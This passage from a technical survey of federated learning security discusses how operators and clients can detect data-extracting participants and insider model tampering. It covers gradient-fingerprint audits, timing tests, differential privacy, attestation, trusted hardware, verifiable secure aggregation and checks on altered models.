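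## Detecting clients whose behaviour the operator cannot see

A passive client's messages can't provide that score, so researchers generally regard passive extraction as undetectable. The survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) lists eavesdropping as "hard to detect due to passive nature". But this conclusion depends on a few assumptions about the training run, and an operator can change the run so that some of them no longer hold.

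### Why passive extraction seems undetectable

The argument has three premises:

1. The client may hold the model. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) points out that a client can inspect everything the server sends it, including the model from every round it joins. Having a copy is therefore no evidence of extraction.
2. The client's messages are normal, because it trains exactly as instructed.
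3. The client's other computation is invisible. The operator sees what arrives over the network but not which programs run on the client's machines.

Let $P$ be the distribution of everything the operator observes about an honest client, and $Q$ the distribution for a passive one. Then for any alarm,

$$\Pr_Q[\text{alarm}] - \Pr_P[\text{alarm}] \le \max_A |Q(A) - P(A)|$$

The right-hand side is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any event $A$. The distance is zero if the operator observes only normal messages. If the operator could also observe something that raised the distance to 0.3, an alarm that goes off for 1% of honest clients could go off for up to 31% of passive ones.

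The argument is valid, so a remedy has to make one of the premises false or else limit what the client can learn.

| Remedy | Premise it attacks | Effect on a passive client |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge-response audit | The messages are normal: a client that has altered its model gives a wrong answer | None, because the client hasn't altered its model |
| Timing the answers | The other computation is invisible: extra work takes time | May reveal work done during the round, but unreliably |
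| Attested training | The messages are normal: hardware certifies that approved code produced the update | None, if the client can still read the model |
| Trusted hardware or encryption that hides the model | The client may hold the model | Leaves it nothing to study until it receives a readable copy |
| Differential privacy | None | Limits what it can learn about each record |

### The challenge-response audit

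Michael Kuehne-Schlinkert of the German company Katulu, in *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (October 2026), describes an audit for federations of about five to fifty named organisations that all trust the server. In each round, the server sends every client the same small batch of examples and asks for a fingerprint of the resulting gradient. A client that has altered the model it received returns a different fingerprint from the one the unaltered model would produce.

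1. The server joins a secret seed $s$ to the round number $t$ and applies SHA-256, a standard hash function that turns any input into a short code:

$$k_t = \text{SHA-256}(s \,\|\, t)$$

The key $k_t$ determines a batch $B_t$ of 16 examples. Clients don't know the seed, so they can't work out the answer in advance.

2. The server computes the gradient for this batch on the current model $w_t$, and each client does the same on its own copy:

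$$g_t = \nabla_w\, \ell(w_t; B_t)$$

3. Both sides round (quantise) every number in the gradient to a multiple of a small step. The step is a fraction $q = 0.01$ of the average size of the gradient's numbers:

$$c_t[r] = \text{round}\left(\frac{g_t[r]}{q\,\overline{|g_t|}}\right)$$

4. They divide the rounded numbers into blocks of 256 and hash each block. The hashes form the fingerprint $h_t$.

5. The server compares each client's fingerprint $h_t^k$ with its own and flags the client if the share of blocks that differ is above a tolerance $\tau$ of 0.05:

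$$\text{mismatch}(h_t^k, h_t) > \tau$$

The rounding and the tolerance are necessary because two honest computers may not get the same gradient. They may add the numbers in a different order, for example, and so make slightly different rounding errors. Suppose the average size is 2.0, which makes the step 0.02. Values of 1.0030 and 1.0031 both round to 50 steps. But 1.0099 rounds to 50 while 1.0101 rounds to 51, and that changes the hash of the whole block. Rounding removes most of the harmless differences, and the tolerance allows for the rest.

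Kuehne-Schlinkert measured these differences on four machines with matching software. Two machines with the same type of processor and operating system disagreed on 0.42% of blocks. The rate was 2.08% when only the operating systems differed, 2.50% when only the processor types differed, and 3.21% when both differed. The generative-network attack, which alters the client's copy of the model, changed 89% of blocks.

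The 5% tolerance is far below the attack's figure but only 1.6 times the highest honest figure, and four machines are a small sample. But the differences between any given pair of systems were consistent, so an operator can measure them before training starts.

The check does not work if clients compute their answers on graphics processors (GPUs). Depending on the input, a GPU and an ordinary processor (CPU) disagreed on between 1.6% and 86.8% of blocks, and disagreement at the upper end looks just like an attack. The audit therefore requires clients to use a CPU, and the server treats a wrong answer as tampering even if the client blames its GPU. This computation is quick for the networks in these tests, which had at most 26.3 million parameters, but would take much longer for a language model with billions.

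### Checking a sample of the blocks

The full fingerprint of the largest network has 102,601 blocks and takes up 1.74 MB. To save time and traffic, the server can use the round's key to pick $S = 256$ blocks at random and ask only for those. This cuts the response to 4.35 kB and the server's work from 231 to 32 milliseconds per round, or 3.8% of the time an honest round took. If an attack changes a share $\phi$ of the blocks, the probability that the sample contains none of them is

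$$(1 - \phi)^S$$

For the generative attack this is practically zero. But the formula omits the tolerance. The server flags a client only if at least 13 of the 256 sampled blocks differ. An attack that changed 3% of blocks would almost certainly alter at least one sampled block, but about 95% of the time it would alter fewer than 13 and go unflagged.

Sampling can also cause false alarms. If a client and the server normally disagree on 3.21% of blocks, as the worst-matched machines did, 13 or more sampled blocks will differ by chance in about 7% of rounds, and the server will count each of those rounds as a wrong answer. The server classifies a client as a manipulator after one wrong answer, so this honest client would have a better than even chance of being misclassified over 12 rounds. The detection tests couldn't reveal this problem because their honest clients matched the server exactly.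 Sampling ten times as many blocks would make these false alarms very rare, and each response would still be only about 44 kB.

### What the audit catches and misses

In the main test, five clients trained an image classifier on 1,500 CIFAR-10 photographs for 12 rounds. One or two of them used the generative attack or another active attack, which alters the model to make membership inference easier. Across eight repetitions, the fingerprint check caught all 48 attackers and flagged none of the honest clients. Every attacker's answer differed from the server's in at least 65% of blocks.

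A second test used quality-control records from a group of manufacturers, and the audit again caught all 48 attackers. It worked equally well with 5, 20 and 50 clients, even when 40% of them were attackers. Unlike the anomaly detectors that compare clients with each other, the audit compares each client with the server's own answer, so a large group of attackers can't change what counts as normal.

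Kuehne-Schlinkert also tested whether an attack could alter the model without affecting the answer. An attack that kept only 1.9% of its usefulness still changed 74% of the rounded numbers in the gradient. In this experiment, only an unaltered model passed the check.

However, the audit covers only the copy of the model that answers the challenge, so a client that extracts data from a second copy passes. When the same 48 attackers did this, the audit caught none of them. A stricter tolerance would not have caught them, because their answers were identical to those of honest clients.

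The audit also doesn't examine the update. A client using Loss Landscape Poisoning, for example, could answer the challenge correctly and then train on its poisoned samples. The operator would need a separate check on the direction of the updates to catch this.

A passive client passes too, because it alters nothing. Such clients still posed a threat in the image test, where a strong membership inference attack identified 15.8% of the training records while wrongly identifying only 0.1% of other records as training data.

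### Timing as a sign of extra work

A client that runs membership tests during a round has more to compute and may answer late. *How to Democratise and Protect AI (2020)* proposed using this against the generative attack, because a client that trains an extra network should take suspiciously long. Kuehne-Schlinkert's audit records the time $\lambda_t^k$ that each client takes to answer and turns it into a score:

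$$z_t^k = \frac{0.6745\,(\lambda_t^k - \text{median}_t)}{\text{MAD}_t}$$

The server calculates the median and the MAD from all the clients' answer times in that round. The factor 0.6745 makes the score comparable to a number of standard deviations if the times are normally distributed. If the MAD is below 10% of the median, the server uses 10% of the median instead, so that tiny delays don't count. It flags scores above 2.5. With a median of 854 milliseconds, an answer has to arrive at least 317 milliseconds later than the median to be flagged. Another version compares each client's time with its own earlier times.

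The version based on a client's own history never caught the passive client in the image tests. A client that runs membership tests in every round is always slow, so the calculation that adjusts for slow hardware also adjusts for the time spent on extraction.

Comparing clients with each other worked better at first. When the clients had similar machines and steady connections, this test caught the passive client every time and raised no false alarms. Kuehne-Schlinkert then added simulated network delays that varied from one message to the next. With up to 100 milliseconds of variation, the test still raised no false alarms, but with 200 milliseconds it flagged half of the honest clients, and with 400 milliseconds it flagged 78%.

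Real connections between companies may be steadier than that. Delays on links from Europe to North America and Australia were typically 109 and 310 milliseconds, but varied by only about 2.5 milliseconds. The results also weren't repeatable, which is a more serious problem. Kuehne-Schlinkert ran identical tests six times on one idle computer, with no long-distance network. With five clients, the version based on each client's history wrongly flagged between 0 and 4 of 16 honest clients, and with twenty clients it flagged between 6 and 18 of 64. The fingerprint results were the same in every run.

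Even a perfect timing test would miss a client that studied its saved models after the round.

The audit's labels also depend on timing. The server classifies a client as extracting data if it answers late in at least two rounds, and as a manipulator if its fingerprint is wrong but its timing is normal. Of the 16 generative attackers the audit caught, it mislabelled 15 as manipulators, because extracting data didn't delay them enough.

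### How the audit compares with differential privacy

Kuehne-Schlinkert measured how much differential privacy reduces accuracy on Texas100, a set of hospital records that researchers often use to test membership inference. The models trained on 10,000 records. AUC is the probability that the attack ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training data, so an attack that guesses at random scores 0.5.

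| Training | Accuracy | Membership inference AUC |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy noise | 53% | 0.79 |
| Differential privacy, $\varepsilon = 8$ | 42% | 0.55 |
| Differential privacy, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 21% | 0.52 |

Kuehne-Schlinkert argues that this loss of accuracy justifies looking for something to use alongside noise. That seems right at $\varepsilon = 1$, where the model lost more than half its accuracy. But at $\varepsilon = 8$ the noise removed more than four-fifths of the attack's advantage over guessing and lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points, which some federations might accept. AUC is an average, though, so a few unusual records may remain much more exposed than the rest.

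These models were trained on data held in one place, so the results may not carry over to a federation. On the manufacturers' data, noise strong enough to hide each client's whole contribution prevented the model from learning at all. The audit doesn't reduce accuracy, but it can't replace the noise, because it detects an active client only after that client has read the models it received and does nothing against a passive one.

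### Certifying how a client trained

Kuehne-Schlinkert suggests that remote attestation could close the gap left by the second copy. In remote attestation, the client's hardware hashes the software it loads and signs the result with a key that the operator can trace to the manufacturer. The operator checks that the hash matches the approved program. Attestation usually relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the hardware that isolates a program and its memory from the rest of the machine and from the machine's owner.

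An attestation made when a program starts doesn't show what happens afterwards, so a client could launch the approved software and then skip a step in the tenth round. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes Sentinel, a system that addresses this by monitoring training as it happens. A recorder inside the trusted environment logs the order in which the program's instructions run and changes to important values, such as the data, the gradients and the learning rate. It signs a hash of this log together with the client's update and a new random number from the server, so the client can't reuse an old report.

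Sentinel was tested against attackers that diverted the training program or replaced its results to plant a backdoor. The backdoor did not work in the final model on either of two image datasets. Monitoring made training about 9% to 20% slower on a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer, and the server took less than 7 milliseconds to check a report.

*VerifiableFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) certifies each training or averaging step separately. The hardware signs a record containing hashes of the step's input, code and output. An auditor links the records by checking that the output of one step matches the input of the next. The auditor can then detect a missing privacy step or a change in the training data from a break in the chain or an unexpected hash.

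This would expose a generative attacker that started adding fakes to its dataset partway through the run, but not a client whose dataset was poisoned from the beginning, a case the paper excludes from its aims. The prototype reduced training speed by less than 12%. The full design requires changes to the processor's built-in software, so the prototype used a substitute with slightly weaker security.

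Neither system detects a passive client. Guo, Paverd and colleagues define their record as proof that "at least one execution of the specified code" produced the result. The client can therefore produce a perfect record and still open the model in another program. For the same reason, attested training doesn't fully solve the problem of the second copy, although Kuehne-Schlinkert suggests that it would.

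It does stop the client from sending an update that approved training didn't produce. An active client therefore can't steer the shared model by tampering with its training, but it can still choose misleading data before the run starts and read everything it receives.

Zero-knowledge proofs could provide similar assurance without special hardware. They let a client prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing its data. Guo, Paverd and colleagues consider them impractical here because the proofs require orders of magnitude more computation.

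### Hiding the model from the client

Trusted hardware can also stop the client from reading the model, so a passive client can't study it in secret. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* describes a scheme in which the server first checks that the client's trusted environment is running the approved program, then sends an encrypted model that only this environment can decrypt. The client's update comes back encrypted too. Other programs on the machine can't read the model, and if the client changes the approved program, the check fails and the server withholds the next model.

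The protection takes some control away from the client, which has to run software it can't inspect on its own confidential records. Quoc and Fetzer (2021) address this in *SecFL* by letting clients verify each other's training as well as the server's. They conclude that attestation can detect "all malicious clients". That is true only if "malicious" means running the wrong software, because a client that feeds poisoned records to the right software would pass attestation.

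NVIDIA's *FLARE Confidential Federated AI*, a version for real federations, is available as a technical preview. It puts the model and training code in an encrypted virtual machine at the client's site, disables logins, restricts network connections and releases the model only after attestation. NVIDIA warns that unless the design extends attestation to the application, the operator won't notice if someone alters the code before launch. It also warns that saved copies of the model on the host's disk may be readable, and that a flaw in the approved software could leak the model from inside the virtual machine.

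Trusted environments can also leak secrets through side channels, which are indirect clues such as timing or power use. If a signing key leaks this way, the client can forge its attestations. VerifiableFL avoids this by keeping the signing key in a separate security chip and no secrets in the protected program, but the client can then read the model. An operator that wants to hide the model has to rely on the trusted environment to keep it confidential, which VerifiableFL was designed to avoid.

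The client's physical control of the machine is another weakness. Sentinel doesn't directly defend against physical attacks, and Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the company considers some of them out of scope. A contract or an independent data centre may therefore matter as much for security as the processor.

Another option is homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers. The client would train a model that it could never decrypt, so its hardware would not need to be trusted. But in 2019, even one round of training a deep network this way could require a very large amount of computation.

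### What trusted hardware costs

Estimates of how much trusted hardware slows training vary widely. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that training steps on four protected GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average as on unprotected ones, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, the slowest case. The GPUs exchange gradients in many small pieces, and the hardware has to encrypt and decrypt each one. Larger pieces helped, but GPT-2-XL still took 3.03 times as long.

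More recent figures are much lower. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared protected and unprotected training on one machine with eight B200 GPUs. With protection, a 41-billion-parameter model took 13% longer per step, and a 43-billion-parameter model of a different design took 11% longer. The increase for the first model was 24% with a less precise number format that normally saves computation. The two studies divided the training between GPUs differently, so the newer hardware may not explain the whole improvement.

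Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, tested speed rather than security. They didn't measure training across several machines, which they expect to be harder because protected GPUs can't exchange data directly over the network. In federated learning, this restriction matters more for a client that trains on its own cluster than for communication between organisations, which exchange only one update per round.

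### After the client receives a copy

Trusted hardware can hide the model only while the model stays inside it. Many organisations join a federation to use the finished model, and Hitaj and colleagues point out that a participant can always attack it once training ends. The operator could keep the finished model in trusted hardware too, so that clients could only query it. The operator could then log the queries, although query attacks would still be possible.

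Attestations from the training run don't cover what a client later does with a readable copy of the model, so a client that passed every check can still start extracting data afterwards. How much it can learn depends on how much can be inferred from the model about its training data. The operator can limit this by using differential privacy during training, but can't change copies it has already handed over.

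## Monitoring when individual updates are hidden

Most detectors of active clients need to see each client's update separately, but secure aggregation gives the operator only the sum. Hiding individual updates from a curious operator therefore also shields a client that sends manipulated ones. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) points out that secure aggregation protects only confidentiality and can't stop clients from submitting malformed updates. Secure aggregation also rules out some robust ways of combining updates. *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) explains that a server can calculate an average from a sum, but not a median.

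Some checks still work when individual updates are hidden. In the challenge-response audit, for example, a client's answer depends on the shared model and a batch the server chose, so the client can send the answer openly without revealing anything about its own records.

### One client in a sum of ten

Suppose ten clients each send one number. Honest numbers vary independently around 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, but the tenth client sends 2.0. An operator that saw this number would find it five standard deviations above the honest average. The sum of ten honest numbers averages 10, with a standard deviation of 0.2 × √10 = 0.63. The tenth client raises the expected sum to 11, which is only 1.6 standard deviations above the honest average of 10. An honest sum would be at least that high about once in 18 rounds.

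A shift of $\mu$ standard deviations in one client's scores becomes a shift of $\mu/\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations in a sum over $n$ clients. The average evidence per round in a CUSUM test is proportional to the square of the shift, so it falls by a factor of $n$. Suppose one client in a federation of ten has scores that shift by half a standard deviation, and the operator accepts one false alarm every 10,000 rounds across the federation. By the Brownian approximation, the detection delay is about 67 rounds if the operator can test all ten clients separately, and about 310 rounds if it can test only the sum. An alarm from the sum also wouldn't identify the client.

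Large manipulations remain visible in the sum of the updates. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2020) shows that a client can force the average to any value if it can estimate what the others will send. If the other nine clients' numbers add up to 9 and the client wants an average of 3, it sends 21. But the operator then sees a sum of 30 instead of 10, which is more than 30 standard deviations away. Loss Landscape Poisoning shows that extraction doesn't require this much control over the average.

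An operator might try to find a malicious client by comparing the summed updates from rounds with and without it. However, *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) cites research showing that a server can infer clients' data from many such sums unless it chooses the groups of clients carefully. The search can therefore expose honest clients' data.

### Aggregating in small groups

The operator can recover some detail by dividing the clients into groups and looking at each group's sum. This is what happens to the five-standard-deviation client:

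| Clients per group | Deviation in the group's sum | Other updates in the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 standard deviations | 9 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 0 |

Smaller groups make the client easier to detect but give everyone less privacy.

*SMTFL* (2025) combines small groups with a way to decrypt individual updates later. One client in each group adds up the group's gradients and uploads the sum, and the system measures how the sum changes the shared model's performance. A storage server also holds each client's gradients in encrypted form, and all the clients jointly manage the keys. If the system detects a malicious client, a majority can agree to decrypt that client's gradients. The method avoids complex cryptography during aggregation, but a dishonest majority could decrypt an honest client's gradients. Performance is also a poor test for extraction, because extraction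 may barely change it.

### Proving that an update stays within bounds

Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, used zero-knowledge proofs to limit the size of updates under secure aggregation:

1. The server announces a limit $B$. Each client trains, shrinks its update if necessary and rounds the numbers in it to short integers.

2. The client commits to each number $w$ using a secret random mask $r$ and two public values, $g$ and $h$:

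$$c = g^{w} h^{r}$$

A commitment works like a sealed envelope. The server can't read $w$, and the client can't change it later.

3. The client attaches a proof that every number is within the limit.

4. The server checks the proofs and flags any client whose proof fails.

5. The server multiplies the clients' commitments, which adds up the numbers inside them:

$$g^{w_1}h^{r_1} \times g^{w_2}h^{r_2} = g^{w_1+w_2}\,h^{r_1+r_2}$$

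The clients help the server find the total of the masks, and the server removes it to obtain the sum of the updates.

This procedure limits the largest number in the update. To limit the update's norm instead, the client also commits to the square of each number and proves that the squares add up to less than $B^2$.

Checking every number is slow, so the server can check a random sample that it picks after the clients have committed. If a fraction $p$ of the numbers are too large, $k$ checks miss all of them with probability about $(1-p)^k$. For $p = 0.5\%$, about 3,700 checks reduce this to one in 100 million. Sampling doesn't work for the norm, because the arithmetic wraps around after a very large number, so one huge unchecked entry could make the sum of squares look small.

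Lycklama and colleagues measured these times per round with 48 clients. The two marked figures are extrapolations.

| Task | Parameters | Secure aggregation alone | Every number checked | Sample checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting | 19,000 | 2 s | 122 s | 20 s |
| Photographs, small model | 62,000 | 2 s | 251 s | 38 s |
| Photographs, larger model | 273,000 | 21 s | 2,216 s* | 131 s |
| Shakespeare text | 818,000 | 881 s | 5,386 s* | 1,114 s |

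Traffic was about 25 times as high as with secure aggregation alone, with or without sampling.

In separate tests, one client could plant a backdoor in a single round by multiplying its update by 30 or 100, and a norm bound prevented this. The bound was much less effective against backdoors aimed at rare inputs, which a model has to memorise. It may also be less effective against data extraction using Loss Landscape Poisoning, since that depends on memorisation too.

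A check on the update's direction, which caught that attack, might be more useful. *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) supports any check that the server can write as additions and multiplications with public settings, including a comparison with the direction of the last combined update. Each client splits its update and its proof into shares and sends one to every other client. If at most $m$ clients are malicious, any $m+1$ shares are enough to reconstruct the update, while $m$ shares reveal nothing. The other clients use their shares to check the proof, and the server excludes clients that fail. The remaining clients then add up their shares of the accepted updates, and the server uses these sums to reconstruct only the total.

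With updates of 1,000 numbers, one round took 2.4 seconds for 100 clients and 10.4 seconds for 250, because the work grows with the square of the number of clients. Traffic is also heavy. Each of 100 clients had to transfer 132 MB for updates of 10,000 numbers.

*Efficient Byzantine-Robust and Provably Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024) has the client prove that its model $w_k$ is close to a reference model $w_S$, which the server trained on its own clean data, in both distance and direction:

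$$\|w_k - w_S\| \le \tau_e, \qquad \cos(w_k, w_S) \ge \tau_c$$

This requires the server to have suitable data, and an honest client with unusual records may fail the test.

Ma and colleagues point out that RoFL has to abandon the aggregation when a client's proof fails, so one malicious client could keep blocking the training. Armadillo removes the client and continues. Its clients encrypt their updates, and a committee of clients helps the server decrypt only the sum of those with valid proofs. This takes three exchanges of messages, compared with 9 to 13 for ACORN-robust, an earlier system with the same protection. In simulations with 1,000 clients, Armadillo took 37 to 55 seconds and ACORN-robust at least 203 to 341 seconds, mostly spent waiting for slow clients.

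In Armadillo, each client's computation took about 1.1 seconds for 1,000 parameters and 15 seconds for 16,000. If the time kept growing in proportion, a billion-parameter model would take each client more than ten days per round on one processor thread. Ma and colleagues say large language models are outside Armadillo's scope.

None of these proofs shows how the client trained or what else it did with the model. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues write the output of their system as

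$$\text{total} = \sum_{\text{honest}} u_k \; + \sum_{\text{some malicious}} u_k$$

where every update $u_k$ is well formed, meaning that it passes the server's check. They note that the malicious clients in the second sum may still violate other clients' privacy. A passive client's proof is valid because its update really is within the bounds.

### Inspecting encrypted updates

With homomorphic encryption, a server could in principle run almost any detector on encrypted updates, but comparisons are the main difficulty. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) explain in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* that a program working on hidden numbers can't skip steps based on their values, because doing so would reveal something about them. It has to do the worst-case amount of work every time, so sorting the clients' values or finding a median takes a lot of computation.

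*SRFed* (2026) avoids most of this by letting the server decrypt a short summary of each client's model. It uses functional encryption, in which a special key reveals the result of one agreed calculation but not the inputs. For layer $l$ of client $k$'s model, the result is the projection onto the same layer of the global model:

$$V_k^{(l)} = \frac{\langle W_k^{(l)}, W^{(l)} \rangle}{\|W^{(l)}\|}$$

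The server sees only one number per layer from each client, or 32 numbers for a model with 32 layers. It uses these numbers to sort the clients into clusters, then rejects one cluster and combines the models in the others. This protects privacy but leaves out most of the information a detector could use. If the server rejects a cluster in every round, it will exclude clients even when all of them are honest.

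Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection*, keep the whole training process encrypted. From time to time they make a separate copy of the global update, add noise to the copy and release it for inspection. The noise doesn't affect the encrypted model or its training.

On a handwriting dataset, the method reached a test loss of 1.09, compared with 2.37 when clients added noise to every update. The estimated $\varepsilon$ was also lower, at 4.32 instead of 7.26. With inspections during training, estimated privacy was similar to or better than with noise alone, and it improved when inspections were rarer. The privacy estimates come from simulated membership inference attacks, so a stronger attack might show more leakage.

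Inspecting noisy copies of the global model won't identify a malicious client. But unlike the other methods here, encrypted training also restricts a passive client to studying those noisy copies while the model stays encrypted.

### Testing the combined model

Under ordinary secure aggregation, the operator can read the combined model and test it on held-out data. This takes few resources, but a general test is unlikely to reveal extraction, and the operator may not have data that resembles the clients' records.

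Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, ask clients to do the testing:

1. The server combines the updates into a candidate model.
2. It sends the candidate to ten randomly chosen clients, together with the most recent accepted models.
3. Each client tests the models on its own data and calculates how the error rate for each class changed from one model to the next. It votes to reject the candidate if the latest change is unusual.
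4. If at least $q$ clients vote to reject, the server keeps the previous model.

The threshold $q$ has to allow for dishonest votes and for honest clients that lack the data to judge. If 3 of the 10 voting clients are malicious and 80% of the honest ones judge correctly, about 5.6 will correctly reject a bad model. Up to 4.4 may wrongly reject a good one, so $q$ should be 5.

Andreina and colleagues tested this on photographs and handwriting, with $q = 5$ and a history of 20 rounds. The votes caught every backdoor. On the photographs they wrongly rejected 2–3% of honest rounds, compared with 11–19% for a server testing alone. They wrongly rejected no honest rounds on the handwriting. But the researchers chose the history length after seeing these results, and with a history of ten rounds the votes missed every attack on the handwriting model.

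The history also creates a privacy risk. Each voter receives 21 earlier models, including some from rounds it didn't join, so a passive client has more models to compare.

Votes are less reliable when clients' data differs. *PoCQ* (2026) has validators judge individual updates in a network of 20 nodes. When the nodes had similar data, 88% of the updates the validators rejected were malicious, but this fell to 58% when the data differed. With differing data, the validators also rejected none of the updates from one of the five attacks.

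*SLVR* (2025) is designed to keep such tests private by checking one client's hidden update against other clients' private data within secure aggregation. *ZKP-FedEval* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs for threshold tests of a model, which could help an operator verify votes. These proofs can show that a client calculated its result correctly, but not that its test data was genuine.

Andreina and colleagues designed their procedure so that clients can use other tests. For example, a client could check whether the new model had suddenly become more likely to produce numbers from the client's own records. This might reveal Loss Landscape Poisoning, although no published experiment appears to have tried it. The check would still not detect a passive client.

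### Running the detector in trusted hardware

The operator can also run an ordinary detector inside a trusted execution environment, whose contents the operator can't see. The clients check the program by attestation, then send it their encrypted updates. The program compares the updates and releases only the combined model and the names of any suspicious clients. It can keep a separate CUSUM for each client.

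*CrowdGuard* (2022) combines trusted hardware with client votes. Protected programs on the clients' machines receive the individual models and test them on local data without revealing the models to the machines' owners. The hardware doesn't guarantee honest votes, so the server still has to filter them.

Running a detector should take much less computation than training, but it may need a lot of protected memory. Fifty updates to a 7-billion-parameter model, at 16 bits per number, need 700 GB unless the program processes them in pieces. The clients also have to trust the hardware's maker and the approved program. Attestation proves the approved detector ran, but a client the detector cleared could still be reading the model.

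### Which protection should give way

Blanco-Justicia and colleagues argue against secure aggregation because a server can't reject harmful updates without examining them. They also don't want to rely on differential privacy, because it reduces accuracy too much. They suggest hiding who sent each update instead of what it contains. A client passes its update to another client, which either submits it to the server or refuses it. If it refuses, the first client tries another client. The server can then inspect every update but isn't told which client produced it.

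This protects privacy only if the updates don't identify their source, and Blanco-Justicia and colleagues limit the proposal to data without names or other identifying details. In a federation of five hospitals, the operator might easily recognise a children's hospital from its update. Anonymous updates also prevent the operator from comparing a client's updates with its earlier ones.

Lycklama and colleagues would keep secure aggregation and accept weaker checks, though they acknowledge that norm bounds don't stop every attack. Without secure aggregation, individual updates would have to be hidden with noise, which they consider impractical in many cases. Splitting the data between independent servers would make stronger checks more efficient, but companies have struggled to set this up. Andreina and colleagues also keep secure aggregation, and detect a backdoor only after it has entered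 the combined model.

A third option is to let the operator see the updates but require it to prove that it treats clients fairly. In the system of Lesaignoux and colleagues, clients publish commitments to their updates, and the server proves that it applied the agreed filter and combined the remaining updates correctly. Generating and checking the proofs takes minutes at the scale they tested. *Kick Bad Guys Out!* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2023) also lets clients verify the server's anomaly detection. Neither system hides the updates from the server, and Lesaignoux and colleagues say adding this protection was beyond the scope of one article.

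Whether to give up secure aggregation to detect extraction depends on which clients the operator is worried about. Giving it up doesn't help against passive clients, and it gives the operator and its insiders another way to read clients' data. Visible updates are easier to justify in a small federation whose members trust the operator and mainly fear active clients. Even there, running the detector in trusted hardware would expose less, if the clients accept the hardware as secure.

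## Insiders who alter the model or the training code

An operator that can see individual updates has to trust everyone who controls its servers. An insider with that control can try gradient inversion on each update as it arrives, which leaves no more trace in the training than a passive client does. But insiders can often extract more by interfering. They can send clients an altered model, so that the updates reveal more about the clients' records, or tamper with the training code, so that the model memorises records for someone to retrieve later.

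Researchers usually attribute the altered model to a "malicious server". A client can't tell whether the whole organisation or one employee is responsible, but the difference matters for detection because an honest operator can check on its own staff.

### Why an altered model reveals more

Consider one neuron that receives a record $x$ directly. It calculates $w \cdot x + b$, where $w$ is its list of weights and $b$ is a single number called the bias, and passes the result on only if it is positive. If one record activates the neuron, the gradients are

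$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} = \delta x, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b} = \delta$$

where $\delta$ measures how strongly the neuron's output affects the loss. Dividing the first gradient by the second gives the record exactly. For the record (3, 5) and $\delta = 0.2$, the gradients are (0.6, 1.0) and 0.2, and the division gives (3, 5). If the record (1, 1) also activates the neuron with the same $\delta$, the totals are (0.8, 1.2) and 0.4, and the division gives only the average of the two records, (2, 3).

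In an ordinary model, many records activate each neuron, so the gradient sent to the server mixes them together. An insider alters the model so that one record dominates part of the gradient. The client then reveals that record by training as instructed and sending the gradient.

The crudest attacks add a layer at the front of the network. *Hear No Evil* (Wang and Li, 2025) points out that these can fail even if the client takes no precautions, because the client already knows the model's design, and standard software for loading weights either reports an error or ignores the extra layer.

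Other attacks keep the model's design and set the weights by hand. Some give every neuron in a layer the same weights and arrange the biases in order, so that neighbouring neurons respond to almost the same records. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce this pattern of weights and biases.

The stealthiest attacks find the altered weights by training. SEER trains the model together with a secret decoder, and can pick out one image, such as the darkest, from a batch of 512. Geminio lets the attacker describe the target in words, such as "human faces", and trains the model so that matching records produce most of the gradient. Neither attack needs an obvious pattern in the weights, so a client has to look at how the model behaves to detect them.

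### Checking the model before training

Carletti, Foggia and colleagues developed three checks for clients in *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*. One examines the weights. The other two compare the new model with the client's own model from the last round it joined, using the client's records. With the standard settings, they work like this:

| Check | When it raises an alarm |
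|---|---|
| Weights | In any fully connected layer, the neurons are nearly identical or copies of each other at different scales, the weights take too few distinct values, or the biases are in perfect order or evenly spaced |
| Loss | At least two of these are true: the largest loss is above 10 and has grown more than tenfold; over 10% of records have losses far above the old average; the 95th percentile has more than tripled; the relative spread has grown by more than half |
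| Gradients | At least two of these are true: the average length has fallen by more than 50%; the spread of lengths has fallen by more than 20%; the average length is below a tenth of its old value |

To find copied neurons, the weight check compares the rank of the weight matrix $W$, which is the number of truly independent rows, with the largest rank possible for a layer of $n$ neurons and $d$ inputs:

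$$R = \frac{\text{rank}(W)}{\min(n, d)}$$

If four neurons with at least four inputs all have the same weights, $R$ is 0.25, well below the alarm threshold of 0.8. The loss check is suited to detecting Geminio, which raises the loss on the records it targets, and the gradient check is suited to detecting SEER, which makes most records' gradients unusually small.

Carletti and colleagues tested the checks on image classifiers against SEER, Geminio and two attacks that use hand-set weights. They simulated federations of 10 and 100 clients, in which the server behaved honestly except in a few rounds, when it sent altered models to selected clients. The checks caught every altered model across 22 combinations of attack, dataset and federation size, with ten runs of each.

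In 19 of the 22 combinations, the checks raised false alarms in fewer than 1% of honest rounds. The other three, all with ten clients, had rates of 7%, 24% and 34%. At 34%, a client would get about 68 false alarms in a 200-round run. With more cautious thresholds, the two highest rates fell to about 4%, and the checks still caught nearly every attack.

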